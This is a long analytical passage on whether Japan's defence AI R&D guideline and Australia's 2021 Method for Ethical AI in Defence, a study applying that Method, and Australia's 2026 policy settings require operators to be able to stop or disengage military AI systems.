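Engineers also have good reasons for not letting a detector stop a weapon by itself. If the detector takes one reading a second and its threshold is set so that it flags 1 per cent of normal readings, the crew gets a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. A weapon that broke off its attack each time would be close to useless. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more real faults. The engineers might sensibly show the warnings to a person instead, and that person would need a stop function.

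Some faults produce no warning. For example, the recognition program may misclassify a fishing boat in bright sunshine as a missile craft without the outlier detector flagging the image as unusual. An officer who looks at the picture can see the mistake, but needs a way to act on it.

In paragraph J's terms, PyOD helps people detect a failure but not respond to it. None of the 14 tools and guides in the appendix is a means of halting a system, and the ministry suggests no tools or guides for B-1, the requirement on operator control. It does recommend consulting experts on past failures of AI systems and looking through a database of AI incidents. A team that followed this advice might well conclude that it needed a stop function, but it would have to reach that conclusion itself.

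### Projects and stages that the guideline does not reach

The guideline covers only research and development, and it applies mainly to projects that build prototypes. The ministry hands risk management over to the SDF units that will use the equipment once testing has shown that they can manage the remaining risks. A stop function that worked in the final trial can still fail after a later software update. B-5 requires developers to plan for acceptable performance throughout the equipment's life, but the guideline provides no review after the equipment enters service.

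Weapons that the ministry buys ready-made also seem to fall outside the guideline, because they involve no Japanese research and development project. This could exclude many of the tens of thousands of uncrewed systems in the draft Defense Buildup Program, depending on how many Japan develops itself.

Soldiers may handle AI systems well before development ends. The ministry recommends lending prototypes to units and using their feedback to improve the systems. It also wants future users to take part in design and testing as early as possible. Both ideas are good for safety, since the people who will work near a system are the most likely to ask for a stop switch. They are also a reason to decide on a stop switch before the first trial, when the AI is least reliable.

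For projects that began before the guideline came out, Japan's Ministry of Defense decides case by case, considering the guideline's aims and how far the work has progressed. Most of the projects in its slides fall into this group. Japan's fiscal year begins in April, and by the ministry's dates, the submarine project ended with fiscal 2024, a few months before the guideline. Work on AI for uncrewed aircraft began in fiscal 2022, and work on the combat-support vessel in fiscal 2024. Only the ground vehicles, listed from fiscal 2025, may have been new enough to go through the whole procedure. The vessel project runs until fiscal 2030, which leaves plenty of time for a full technical review, but the ministry has not committed to one.

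The ministry left the detailed review procedures to separate rules, which do not appear to be public as of early December 2026. These rules might include a question about stopping, or instructions for when a prototype fails a technical question. The guideline is supposed to give companies predictability, but without access to the rules, a company cannot use them to find out whether its drone needs a stop function.

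The ministry calls the guideline a "living document" and plans to update it, but there appears to be no second version yet. A new version could settle the matter by adding a question under B-6, such as "Can the operator break off an attack and switch off the AI function?"

### Ministry officials as reviewers

Much depends on the reviewers' judgment because so many of the questions use words such as "appropriate". The Japan Times describes objectivity and reliability as a "key challenge" for the guideline, since ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The ministry has said that it wants the guideline to promote the use of AI in equipment, so an official who objects to a colleague's drone because it has no stop function may be delaying something their superiors want.

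The guideline partly answers this criticism. Legal experts must take part in the first review, and AI specialists, who can consult people from outside, carry out the second. In both reviews, a separate body questions the project office, so the office does not approve its own weapon. But this independence is limited, since the Ministry of Defense's slides mark both reviewing bodies and the project managers as "Gov." and only the outside AI experts as "Private Sector". The outside experts advise the reviewers but do not make decisions, and the ministry judges when consulting them is necessary.

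The guideline's review arrangement is fairly strict by the usual standards of Japan's Ministry of Defense. The ministry's general rules for evaluating research and development, as amended in July 2023, base project evaluations on self-assessment by the body under evaluation. The guideline keeps that approach for low-risk equipment and adds a separate review for weapons.

Japan's Ministry of Defense also has a more independent model in the external evaluation committee of its Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency. The ministry set up the committee to be organisationally independent. It gathers the views of outside scholars and other experts on technical aspects of research projects, and its findings go into a report. The ministry could have given the committee a part in the AI reviews, but the guideline does not mention it. Secrecy may be one reason, as a full account of how to halt a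 weapon would also interest an enemy. That is a reason to choose outside reviewers carefully and give them security clearance, but a weaker reason to exclude them.

The reviewers' independence would matter less if they had to answer a precise question about stopping. A reviewer who wants to approve a system can find almost any degree of operator control "appropriate", but has much less leeway in judging whether a drone broke off its attack within two seconds of the order in every trial.

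The other weakness The Japan Times identifies is that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much AI data companies disclose when that data is tied to their intellectual property. Reviewers can hardly judge fairness or transparency under B-3 and B-4 without information about the training data and the algorithms. Checking a stop function depends less on disclosure, because testers can order a halt and watch what the machine does even if the company has not shown them any of its code.

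## Australia's 2021 method for ethical AI in defence

The Method, the report on Australia's 2019 workshop, contains the words "disengagement" and "deactivation" once each, both in an American principle reprinted in an appendix. The Method also offers project teams three tools for managing ethical risk, but none of them includes an item about stopping a system.

The Method is not an official position of Defence, and Devitt and colleagues describe the three tools as still under internal review. Devitt and Copeland (2022), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, confirm that the government had not formally adopted the Method, but add that the company Athena AI had and that Australia was trying it out in a research programme with its allies. In the Australian Department of Defence's (2021) press release on the Method, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts said she expected the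 tools to be useful on projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft.

### From 84 hypotheses to 20 topics

The workshop behind the Method took place in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The air force, the Defence Science and Technology Group and a research centre for autonomous systems organised it, and 104 people from 45 organisations attended. They included officers, lawyers, philosophers, and people from the International Committee of the Red Cross and arms manufacturers such as BAE Systems and Thales.

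Participants sat at eight tables, most of which covered a single use of AI, such as applying force, supplying troops or managing staff. They typed hypotheses into an online platform called BetterBeliefs. Each hypothesis had to be a simple proposition that a reasonable person could accept or reject, such as the organisers' example that dogs ought to be the only pets in an aircraft cabin. Other users could then vote on it, attach evidence for or against it, and rate the quality of one another's evidence, which ranged from Wikipedia pages to journal articles.

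Only 56 of the 104 participants used the platform. By the time it closed at the end of August, they had added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. A hypothesis had to pass four thresholds to count towards the results:

- a weight of evidence above 7, on a score that supporting evidence raises and refuting evidence lowers
- a degree of belief above 0.8, meaning that more than 80 per cent of those who voted on it agreed
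- more than 2 pieces of evidence
- more than 11 contributors

These thresholds were hard for such a small group to meet. If 12 people voted on a hypothesis, 10 votes in favour would be enough (0.83) but 9 would not (0.75), so three dissenting votes could exclude it. The average hypothesis had about 2.7 pieces of evidence when it needed 3, and about 11.5 votes when it needed 12 contributors.

Devitt and colleagues took the hypotheses that passed and combined them with existing ethical frameworks and advice from Defence. They arranged the result as 20 topics under five headings, which they call facets.

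| Facet | Topics | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Command; education | Who is responsible for AI? |
| Governance | Effectiveness; integration; transparency; human factors; scope; confidence; resilience | How is AI controlled? |
| Trust | Safety; test and evaluation; misuse and risks; supply chain; sovereign capability; data subjects; authority pathway | How can AI be trusted? |
| Law | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender | How can AI be used lawfully? |
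| Traceability | Accountability; explainability | How are the actions of AI recorded? |

A topic on stopping fits most naturally under the facet "How is AI controlled?" Devitt and colleagues introduce this facet with the nine stages of the System of Control for weapons that Australia had presented at the UN weapons talks. They also quote the chief of the defence force, General Angus Campbell, who considered human discretion important "at some point" but expected that point to vary. For some weapons it could come before launch, in which case a stop function would have no use.

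### The checklist, the risk matrix and the contractor's plan

The first tool, the checklist, has six items. A project team should:

- A: describe the military context in which it will use the AI
- B: explain what types of decisions the AI supports
- C: explain how the AI works with human operators so that decisions are effective and ethical, and what countermeasures protect against misuse
- D: explain which frameworks it will use
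- E: employ experts to guide development
- F: use appropriate verification and validation techniques to reduce risk

Item C addresses stopping only by implication, if at all. A team building an armed drone could answer it by describing the operator's halt command, but an answer that described only a clear screen, a training course and a password would also be complete. The second half of the item is about misuse, which is a different problem from malfunction. A password keeps an intruder from launching the drone, but it does not help an authorised operator whose drone has targeted the wrong truck.

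Item F would help if somebody had already decided that the drone needed a stop function. Verification means checking a system against its specification, so testers will find out whether a halt command works if the specification includes one. If the specification omits the command, the drone can pass every test without having it.

The second tool, the risk matrix, is a table where a team records an activity, the ethical issue it addresses, the level of risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the current status. It is a sensible way to make sure somebody deals with a known problem. A team could write "operator cannot break off an attack", rate the risk as high, and give an engineer until June to fix it. But the matrix is blank, so the team has to think of the problem first. The Method's one completed example is about removing bias from an algorithm.

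In the risk column, teams estimate the risk "to the project objectives" of leaving an issue unaddressed. The completed example lists possible support from stakeholders as the benefit of removing bias. By this definition, a missing stop function is a high risk if it could delay the project or lose it support, and the danger to people near the weapon counts only indirectly.

Athena AI makes software that warns operators about people and objects they must not attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence: A case study on developing trustworthy autonomous systems* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes its development. The team began with the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, which led it to ask what would happen if something went wrong or the system mislabelled something. It then entered the risks in its matrix and reviewed them at every milestone. Questions like these could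 easily lead a team to a stop function, but the Method's own checklist does not include them.

The third tool is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP), for larger projects whose ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", which Devitt and colleagues do not specify. A contractor would write the plan and submit it to the government, which could use it to follow the contractor's work and prepare its Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons. The Method contains only draft instructions for writing the plan, marked as not approved for official use.

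The draft is much more detailed than the checklist, and its instructions use "shall", the usual word for an obligation in a contract. The contractor shall describe:

- the AI's functions, its surroundings and the decisions it makes or supports
- how it works with human operators, and the countermeasures in the software against misuse
- the ethical frameworks and the legal and ethical experts behind it
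- the tests of its legal and ethical aspects, and the milestones at which they take place
- the supervision of subcontractors, and what the contractor expects of the government
- the division of functions between people, hardware and software
- the method for answering the five facet questions
- the training that operators and maintenance staff need
- the legal and ethical working group, if the contract calls for one

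None of this is about stopping military AI, though two parts come fairly close. A contractor who has to divide functions between people and software may well ask which of them can call off an attack, and the question "How is AI controlled?" could prompt the same thought. But "shall" applies to the plan, not to the weapon. A contractor could truthfully answer that the operator controls the missile by choosing its target, and that nobody can recall it after launch. The plan would then be complete, and any objection would have to come from the government.

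The draft also refers to the government's "legal and ethical assurance requirements". These would be an obvious place for a rule on stopping, but the Method does not list them. The draft's only reference document is an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with Xs in place of a document number. Devitt and Copeland write that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework for military AI, so contractors would have been planning to meet unpublished requirements.

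Outside commentators disagree about the tools. In 2021 the analyst Lockman, quoted by Devitt and Copeland, praised the contractor's plan as one of the most concrete practices any US ally had developed, and said the tools let the government check that contractors have dealt with the ethical risks they identified. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, object that the Method does not show how to derive ethical requirements from its facets, and that its guidance is not specific enough for decision-makers.

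If a contractor has identified the lack of a stop function as a risk, the method's tools make that risk hard to forget. But a contractor who starts with the question "How is AI controlled?" has no set way to get from that question to a rule such as "the operator must be able to break off an attack", and another contractor could get from the same question to a rule about passwords.

### The American principle in Appendix A

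A table in Appendix A compares the five facets with other organisations' ethical principles. In the governance row, Devitt and colleagues quote the American principle that AI should be "governable". Under this principle, military AI should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and its design should allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems that show unintended behaviour, "escalatory or other".

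The Defense Innovation Board, a panel advising the US defence secretary, proposed this version in October 2019. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, reports that the original text mentioned only the ability to disengage or deactivate systems. The board added the words "human or automated" after some members argued that this left too much to chance. The Arms Control Association had asked the board for a more specific rule, that autonomous systems should deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators.

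The Pentagon removed the added words when it adopted the principles in February 2020, as C4ISRNET reported in *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The general in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre attributed most of the wording changes to lawyers. The US Department of Defense's official text refers only to "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" and no longer specifies whether a person or a machine stops them. The Method came out a year later but still quotes the board's version.

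Both American versions are broad ethical principles that set design requirements. In the board's text, which the US Department of Defense also published, AI systems "should be designed and engineered" with these abilities. The Method includes the same sentence only for comparison. Devitt and colleagues state that they refer to such frameworks for information only and do not recommend any one set of principles.

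The Australian topics next to the American principle are the seven under governance, from effectiveness to resilience, and "empowerment", which the text does not discuss. The same row includes "human control of technology", a theme from a Harvard review of AI principles. The American principle and the Harvard theme are the entries closest to stopping military AI, and both are in the columns for other people's work.

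One could argue that Devitt and colleagues put the American principle beside governance because they thought governance included the ability to stop a system. They probably did see a connection. But a project team fills in the checklist, not the appendix, and nothing in the checklist would send it to that row in search of a requirement. (A footnote to item D does send teams to Appendix A for examples of frameworks. A team that chose the American principles as its framework would have committed itself to a stop function, while one that chose the Australian government's civilian principles would not.)

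### The topics closest to stopping

Under "command", Devitt and colleagues list how to manage malfunctions among the issues for future research. This is the clearest evidence that they had noticed the problem and left it open.

Of the 20 topics, "resilience" seems the most likely to cover stopping an AI system. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* defines it, following a 2006 book on engineering, as a system's ability to "foresee, contain, and recover" from abnormal situations. Containing a situation means keeping it from getting worse, and stopping a drone that has begun to follow the wrong vehicle would do that.

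However, a resilient system is mainly one that keeps working. "A Method for Ethical AI in Defence" goes on to discuss using AI to detect anomalies, especially cyber-attacks, and probabilities to decide how and when to reconfigure the system. A drone that detected a fault in one camera and switched to another would be resilient in this sense, although nobody had stopped it. Deactivation is almost the opposite, because it ends the system's operation to prevent harm.

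Under "confidence", *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* says that people need to understand when they can trust an AI system and when they will have to intervene. This matters because a recognition program can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Many such programs end with a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a program can identify only three kinds of vessel and gives a picture the scores 4 for missile craft, 1 for ferry and 0 for tanker. Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 58.3. The program therefore reports a missile craft with 94 per cent confidence.

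But if the picture shows an oil platform, all three answers are wrong. The 94 per cent means only that "missile craft" fits better than "ferry" or "tanker". Devitt and colleagues therefore want a second measure, of whether the program's model includes the right category, and they note that softmax cannot provide it. This measure would give an operator a much better idea of when to step in. Like the outlier detector in Japan's R&D guideline, however, it would only provide a warning, and Devitt and colleagues do not discuss a control that would stop the system.

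The list of desirable properties under the topic of "safety" also lacks a way to halt the system's actions. It includes avoiding harmful side effects, coping with unfamiliar surroundings and allowing people to check what the system does.

The Method's closest equivalent to disengagement is under "protected symbols and surrender". In 2018, Jason Scholz, who later co-wrote the Method, and the ethicist Jai Galliott proposed "minimally just AI", or MinAI, software that recognises what a weapon must never attack and prevents the attack. If a missile's camera picked out a red cross on a roof, MinAI would divert the missile. It could also keep an anti-aircraft missile from hitting an airliner such as flight MH17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Scholz and Galliott contrast MinAI with "MaxAI", a machine that would also judge which actions are acceptable. MinAI's task is simpler, and Devitt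 and colleagues believe that armed forces could already use it in all existing types of conventional weapon.

When MinAI turns a missile away from a hospital, the missile disengages faster than any operator could have ordered. If armed forces fitted MinAI widely, it could save many lives. But MinAI reacts to protected targets, not to faults in the weapon. If a missile's guidance software mistook a fishing boat for a warship, MinAI would intervene only if MinAI itself identified the boat correctly. It also relies on machine learning, which can miss a red cross in smoke. An enemy could also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, a war crime that the MinAI paper discusses at some length.

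Roberson and colleagues describe how Athena AI's developers built on MinAI from the start of their project in 2018. The software looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns the operator when it finds any. It does not stop the attack, because the operator remains responsible for that decision. Switching Athena AI off during a malfunction would not make a weapon safer, because the operator would lose the warnings but could still fire. Deactivating this kind of software may therefore be more dangerous than leaving it on.

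Under "de-escalation", Devitt and colleagues give the example of an American strike on Iran that President Trump called off. He had approved it after Iran shot down an American drone on 20 June 2019. By his own account, he cancelled it ten minutes before it was due to begin, after learning that about 150 people would probably die. He did not consider that proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

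The example concerns a political decision in which Trump changed his mind about a plan that people had made and were about to carry out, and nothing had malfunctioned. The paper uses it to suggest that losing a drone provokes a milder response than losing a pilot. The example has some relevance to stopping military AI, since an order to call off a strike is useful only if the forces carrying it out can still obey. Whether an autonomous weapon already in flight could obey would depend on its design. The paper does not make this connection, and Appendix A puts the American words about "escalatory" behaviour beside governance rather than de-escalation.

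### The argument that human intervention can do harm

Devitt and colleagues also write that human intervention can be counterproductive, particularly when events move fast, and that people make mistakes both by acting and by failing to act. Their example is automatic countermeasures, which can respond to an attack faster than any person. They warn that people who rely on automation may lose the skills they would need to take over from it.

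Suppose a ship's radar first detects an approaching missile 6 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds before it hits. If an officer pauses the automatic defences for 10 seconds to make sure the target is real, the missile covers half the distance. If the officer then decides wrongly, the ship may be lost because the officer used the stop function.

People can misjudge a situation even when their equipment reports it correctly. Elsewhere, the Method describes how the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer showed a civilian signal from the aircraft, but several of the crew remembered a military one and reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. A crew that was similarly mistaken could override a machine that was correctly holding its fire.

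The argument is sound against relying on a person to stop the system, but not against automatic disengagement, which can be as fast as the system it interrupts. The Defense Innovation Board's phrase "human or automated", which Devitt and colleagues reprint, covers both kinds of disengagement.

The Defense Innovation Board had also warned, in its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, that AI systems facing an enemy's systems might act too fast for decision-makers to find a way out of an escalating conflict. It compared this to the stock market, where circuit breakers halt trading when prices reach preset thresholds. For military AI, it suggested limiting the type or amount of force, separating AI systems from one another, and requiring several layers of authorisation.

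A circuit breaker for a ship's air defences might let them fire eight interceptors and then require a new order. If the software had begun to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, it would have to stop after eight shots, even if nobody had noticed the fault. The limit would also leave the ship waiting for permission in a real attack by twelve missiles, with four still on their way. Engineers could raise the limit, but a faulty system would then do more damage before it stopped. People still make the judgment, though they make it in advance, when they have time to think but cannot know exactly what will happen.

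An automatic stop also responds only to conditions its designers foresaw. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can be flexible and sensitive to context in ways that "brittle" AI is not. This is a good reason to keep a human stop wherever there is time to use one. The operator of an armed drone that circles a town for six hours has plenty of time to stop it. For most of the vehicles that Australia and Japan are developing, the danger of a hasty human decision is therefore a reason to add an automatic stop to the manual one rather than replace it.

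### Why a missing topic does not mean a rejected one

The list of 20 topics does not show that the experts at the Canberra workshop considered stopping unimportant. Devitt and colleagues left failed hypotheses out of the Method, and a hypothesis on stopping could have failed for any of several reasons.

Perhaps nobody proposed a way to stop military AI. Nearly half the participants never used the platform, and the organisers did not record the speakers' remarks as data. They also left out a table on command because the topic overlapped with the others, although they knew that AI might affect command more than any other military function. Calling off an attack is a commander's decision, so a table on command might well have discussed it.

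Alternatively, someone may have proposed a hypothesis on stopping, but too few people responded. A hypothesis such as "operators should always be able to switch off a weapon" could win every vote and still fail for lack of evidence, because people seldom look for evidence of something that seems obvious. With two supporting articles and 30 votes in favour, it would have missed the threshold by one article. It could also have failed if a fifth of the voters were thinking of missile defence and disagreed with "always". The published results do not distinguish between these cases. A hypothesis on stopping may also have passed, and the authors may have absorbed it into a broader topic, such as scope or resilience.

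The workshop ended on 1 August 2019 and the platform closed on 31 August, two months before the Defense Innovation Board published its proposal, so participants cannot have rejected the American principle. Devitt and colleagues added the principle afterwards, and they acknowledge that a single workshop cannot produce an exhaustive list.

The omission from the three tools is harder to excuse. The workshop's organisers wrote the tools, so no hypothesis had to pass a vote to be included. The Method also included the American wording in its own appendix. The brochure that Devitt and colleagues issued for project managers reprints the checklist and the risk matrix and summarises the contractor's plan, but it leaves out Appendix A, so a manager who worked only from the brochure would not have seen the words "disengagement" and "deactivation".

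## The Australian method applied to a command system for uncrewed vehicles

The first formal application of the Method produced several questions about overriding an AI system, but no recommendation for a stop function. Gaetjens and colleagues applied the Method's 20 topics to a hypothetical system that would let one person command a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. They asked whether that person could take manual control if the software failed, but not how the person would call off an attack.

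### One operator and 17 vehicles

Gaetjens and colleagues modelled their system on Allied IMPACT, research software that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built together. In an exercise called Autonomous Warrior 2018, a single operator used it to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. One such vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the operator was doing the work of 68 people. (The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022), a news item about the study, has 86, probably a slip.)

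The operator directs the vehicles by calling "plays", an idea from American football. If the operator calls "search an area", the software proposes a vehicle and a plan, and the operator approves them. A module called COMPACT checks plans against rules, such as those on the use of airspace. Commanders approve some routine tasks beforehand, and the software carries these out without the operator's approval.

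The study also adds abilities that future systems will probably have. Software would estimate how busy the operator is from their voice and eye movements, and take over some of their tasks when they are overloaded. Machine learning might also replace the person who watches the pictures from the vehicles. Both changes would make faults harder to notice, because the software would make the most decisions when the operator had the least attention to spare, and nobody else would be watching the pictures.

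Even without these additions, 17 vehicles are a lot to watch. If an operator looks at each in turn for ten seconds, a fault that begins just after a check goes unseen for 160 seconds unless the software raises an alert. Operators in the 2018 exercise sometimes missed critical information because there were no alerts. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how many vehicles one person can reasonably manage and be accountable for, but don't suggest a number.

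Allied IMPACT had functions that could help to disengage a vehicle. Operators could change a vehicle's plan, and one module could add or remove vehicles during a mission. The study mentions these among the software's general features and does not discuss whether they would work during an attack.

### Permission before firing and the power to stop afterwards

The Authority Pathway, the module closest to weapons, takes the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released. The steps follow the law of armed conflict, and one requires a commander to authorise the attack. Gaetjens and colleagues consider this an advantage because a person judges whether the attack is lawful and it is clear who is responsible.

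All nine steps come before the weapon is released. A commander can prevent the attack by refusing permission, but once the last step is complete, the module can no longer control the weapon. If a school bus pulls up beside the target while the weapon is in flight, the operator needs a separate way to abort the attack.

A careful permission procedure reduces the number of attacks that need to be called off, but it can fail. In the 2018 exercise, the Authority Pathway once failed to update during a weapons engagement, and another module gave details of an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. Operators could not always tell which of several engagements the module was referring to. The study warns that a mistake with this module could leave an operator liable for war crimes. The same confusion would weaken a stop function, since an operator looking at the wrong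 engagement may call off the wrong attack.

Devitt, who co-wrote the study, later considered in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) whether people could give permission even earlier. They would authorise an autonomous system's actions in advance, through a kind of contract, when events will move too fast for them to decide at the time. Such a contract would be another permission if it listed only what the weapon was allowed to do, but it could also include conditions under which the weapon must break off, which would amount to automatic disengagement.

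### Questions about override and loss of control

The study's Appendix C analyses the 20 topics. Most of its findings are questions for developers to consider, and a few became recommendations or priority findings. The table also includes one point about override that appears only in the study's advice on training.

| Question or finding | Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Should operators or commanders be able to override the system in all cases? | Command | Referred to a proposed accountability framework, but absent from the list of questions for it |
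| Could operators carry on with their missions if the AI failed? | Effectiveness | A general call for backups |
| After a failure between components, could operators take full manual control and cope with the work? | Integration | Developers should consider what information and training operators need |
| Should operators be able to switch off the monitoring of their mental workload? | Human factors | None |
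| How would the system survive an attack and recover from a catastrophe? | Resilience | Advice to developers on backups, separation of components and maintenance |
| Should operators be able to override a rule built into the software? | Authority pathway | An open question among the priority findings for developers |
| Operators and commanders need to know how to override the system, and with what consequences | Education and training | A recommended subject for Defence's training |

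The first question is the broadest, because overriding the system "in all cases" would include breaking off an attack. Gaetjens and colleagues write that Defence needs clear guidelines on this question for every AI-driven system, so they recommend an accountability framework. But the questions they list for the framework are mainly about which decisions AI may make, who answers for them and how much that person must understand. The question closest to stopping the system is whether a person should have to give authorisation once the software has made a certain number of decisions alone. This requirement would work much like the circuit breaker the Defense Innovation Board had in mind.

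Gaetjens and colleagues borrow the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine's action despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One obvious remedy is to give that person more control, including a way to stop the machine. The study mostly recommends clearer responsibility and better training instead, which do not ensure that an operator can call back a drone. Australia's Department of Defence has since made individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions part of its 2026 policy settings.

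The study comes closest to requiring some form of override in its recommendation on training. Operators can be taught to override a system only if it has an override, so the recommendation implies that one exists. However, it is addressed to the people who plan training, and an engineer working from the priority findings for developers would not see it there.

In the question about built-in rules, "override" means almost the opposite of stopping. The operator wants the system to do something its software forbids, such as crossing closed airspace or ignoring an outdated rule. Such an override removes a restraint, whereas a stop function adds one, and engineers can provide either without the other. They would have good reason to make a stop easy to use and a rule hard to override. Gaetjens and colleagues recognise part of this when they ask how to balance flexibility against abuse.

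The clearest question about deactivation concerns the monitoring of operators' voices and eyes. It appears beside a worry that operators might feel the software was constantly assessing them, and it did not become a recommendation. There is no equivalent question about the software that picks routes or might one day identify targets.

The study comes closest to working against a stop function in its treatment of resilience. If a vehicle loses contact with Allied IMPACT, it can complete its mission and then return to a set position. Gaetjens and colleagues describe this as the main resilience feature of the existing software. It makes sense for a drone photographing a coastline, but if an enemy jammed an armed drone's radio, the attack would continue and the operator would be unable to stop it. The Arms Control Association had asked the Defense Innovation Board for the opposite, automatic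 deactivation when contact is lost. The study does not compare the two approaches.

A full safety analysis, which might have covered stopping, was beyond the study's resources. Gaetjens and colleagues concentrated on biased training data, a danger they considered distinctive of AI. If software learned to recognise buildings from Western houses and skyscrapers, it might misidentify buildings in the Middle East, and people could destroy them by mistake. They therefore recommend a policy on data.

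### The scenarios

Gaetjens and colleagues also wrote seven scenarios to help Defence staff explore the risks. Two are about unfair treatment of personnel, and the other five take place during operations or exercises.

In the scenario on overriding the system, an operator has to send a drone on an urgent surveillance mission, but the software recommends a route that is too slow. Air traffic control has no objection to a faster route that briefly crosses civilian airspace, but COMPACT blocks it. The operator cannot find out why or reach the person in charge of COMPACT, so they approve the slow route and the drone arrives after the mission has ended. The override the operator wanted would have sent the drone by the faster route, but would not have stopped anything.

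In the scenario on the transfer of tactical control, one invented country, Dragonia, has lent a drone to another, Aldova. Dragonia's rules of engagement still apply to the drone. When the mission crosses a border, those rules no longer allow the drone to operate, and the operator must either break them or leave soldiers on the ground without cover. The drone is working properly, but people could die if it is withdrawn. The study raises the questions of who is responsible for the outcome and how operators can know which rules the software contains. It does not address whether Dragonia could recall the drone after handing over control, which the two countries would need to settle before the loan.

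In the attack scenario, a cyberattack disables the command system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles. The operator loses the routes, the plays and the Authority Pathway, and has to do by hand work that would normally take about 120 people. The operator learned manual control in training but has not practised it for months. Engineers cannot repair the system quickly because they lack information about parts that other countries built.

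Although an enemy causes the shutdown, this is a useful warning about deactivation, because switching off the command software would leave the same operator with the same 30 vehicles. Deactivating it safely would require a fallback action for the vehicles, such as holding their position or returning to base. Gaetjens and colleagues ask how far Defence can cut staff before people become unable to take over, but they do not describe what the vehicles do while the operator struggles to catch up.

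A stop function would have been little help in the scenario on conflicting information. A ground vehicle finds toys and children's books in a building, and the software classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers outside suspect that they are enemy fighters. The commander trusts the software and chooses tear gas, which the operator releases after using the Authority Pathway. The people who run out are fighters and attack the soldiers. Nobody knew about the mistake in time to stop the action, so two remedies discussed in the study, confidence ratings and training in how to question the software, fit this case better. The scenario also shows that people can follow a permission procedure correctly and still approve the wrong action.

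A scenario about a training exercise comes closest to a decision about stopping. An operator is tired, so the software takes over assigning vehicles. Its choices get steadily worse, partly because it is not allowed to reassign vehicles that the operator has already given a task. By the time the operator notices, correcting the assignments would disrupt many missions, so they let the missions continue and several fail. The operator believes they would have done better without the takeover. A button for declining it would have let them test that belief. The study's questions are instead about how much the software should control and whether the operator deserves any blame.

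### Three months' work by one analyst

None of this proves that Gaetjens and colleagues considered a stop function unnecessary. One person worked on the study full-time, from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021, and an appendix gives the time available as only about eight weeks. The team interviewed six experts, two of them co-authors of the study, and watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT. They did not thoroughly examine Defence's existing policies, some of which may already deal with stopping. Nobody tested the scenarios. Allied IMPACT was also a research system that its developers never meant to deploy, so a missing safety function would mean little.

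The study is a better test of the Method's topics than of its tools, because the team replaced much of the checklist with the 20 topics and did not use the risk matrix or the contractor's plan. Devitt had co-written the Method and could explain what the topics meant. Even so, the team used the topics to identify the need for override, manual control and recovery, but did not arrive at a way of halting an attack. A contractor with less time and no author of the Method to consult would probably not do better.

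Gaetjens and colleagues found the Method comprehensive and effective overall. The new topics they suggest include data, interfaces and "contestability", but not stopping. They also propose reducing each topic to three or four questions for teams to use when filling in the checklist, and rating each topic's risk from 1 to 3, where 3 means that the team must address the risk before deployment. If one of the questions were "Can the operator break off an attack?" and a "no" were rated 3, the Method would contain a firm review criterion for stopping.

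In the Defence Science and Technology Group's news item, Gaetjens advises developers to think from the very start about how people will use a system, because that is very hard to add later. A stop command is also very hard to add later, so developers would need to plan for it from the start.

### Athena AI and a later toolkit

The shorter case study, on the targeting software Athena AI, does not mention disengagement or shutdown either. The omission matters less here because, as Roberson and colleagues describe it, Athena AI only advises the operator.

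A former military legal officer gave the developers scenarios of difficult decisions, and workshops with philosophers, lawyers and other experts produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The project reviews the framework every six months to take account of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers. The developers can trace each version of the software to its training data and test results, which should make it easier to find the cause of a fault.

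The ability to disengage a weapon would matter in one of the paper's examples, an attack on a vehicle driving through a town, where the danger to people nearby changes constantly. If Athena AI detected a child beside the road after launch, its warning would be useful only if the operator could still divert the weapon. Whether the operator could do so depends on the weapon's design, but Roberson and colleagues write only about the software that gives the advice.

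Athena AI is also a weak independent test of the Method, because some of the project's methods became tools in the Method. Devitt and Scholz, who co-wrote the Method, also co-wrote the paper, as did Bornstein of the Athena AI company.

Trusted Autonomous Systems, the research centre that helped organise the Canberra workshop, has since produced a Responsible AI for Defence toolkit. The centre's chief executive, Glen Schafer, told the trade publication Defence Connect that the toolkit helps users identify and manage the legal, regulatory and ethical considerations of autonomous systems. This description is too general to show whether the toolkit builds on the Method or covers disengagement or shutdown. The centre has also developed a code of practice for autonomous vessels. Schafer said these products address a lack of established assurance and accreditation requirements, which had been a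 problem for early users of autonomous systems.

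## Australia's 2026 policy settings for responsible use of AI in defence

In March 2026 Australia replaced informal advice on military AI with official departmental policy. The policy settings bind the Department of Defence, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency, and staff "must" follow most of the rules. The text does not contain the words "disengage", "deactivate", "override", "halt" or "stop".

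The policy is a few pages long and covers AI from research to decommissioning. It applies to every type of AI, including the most advanced general-purpose models, and to both warfighting and support functions such as logistics.

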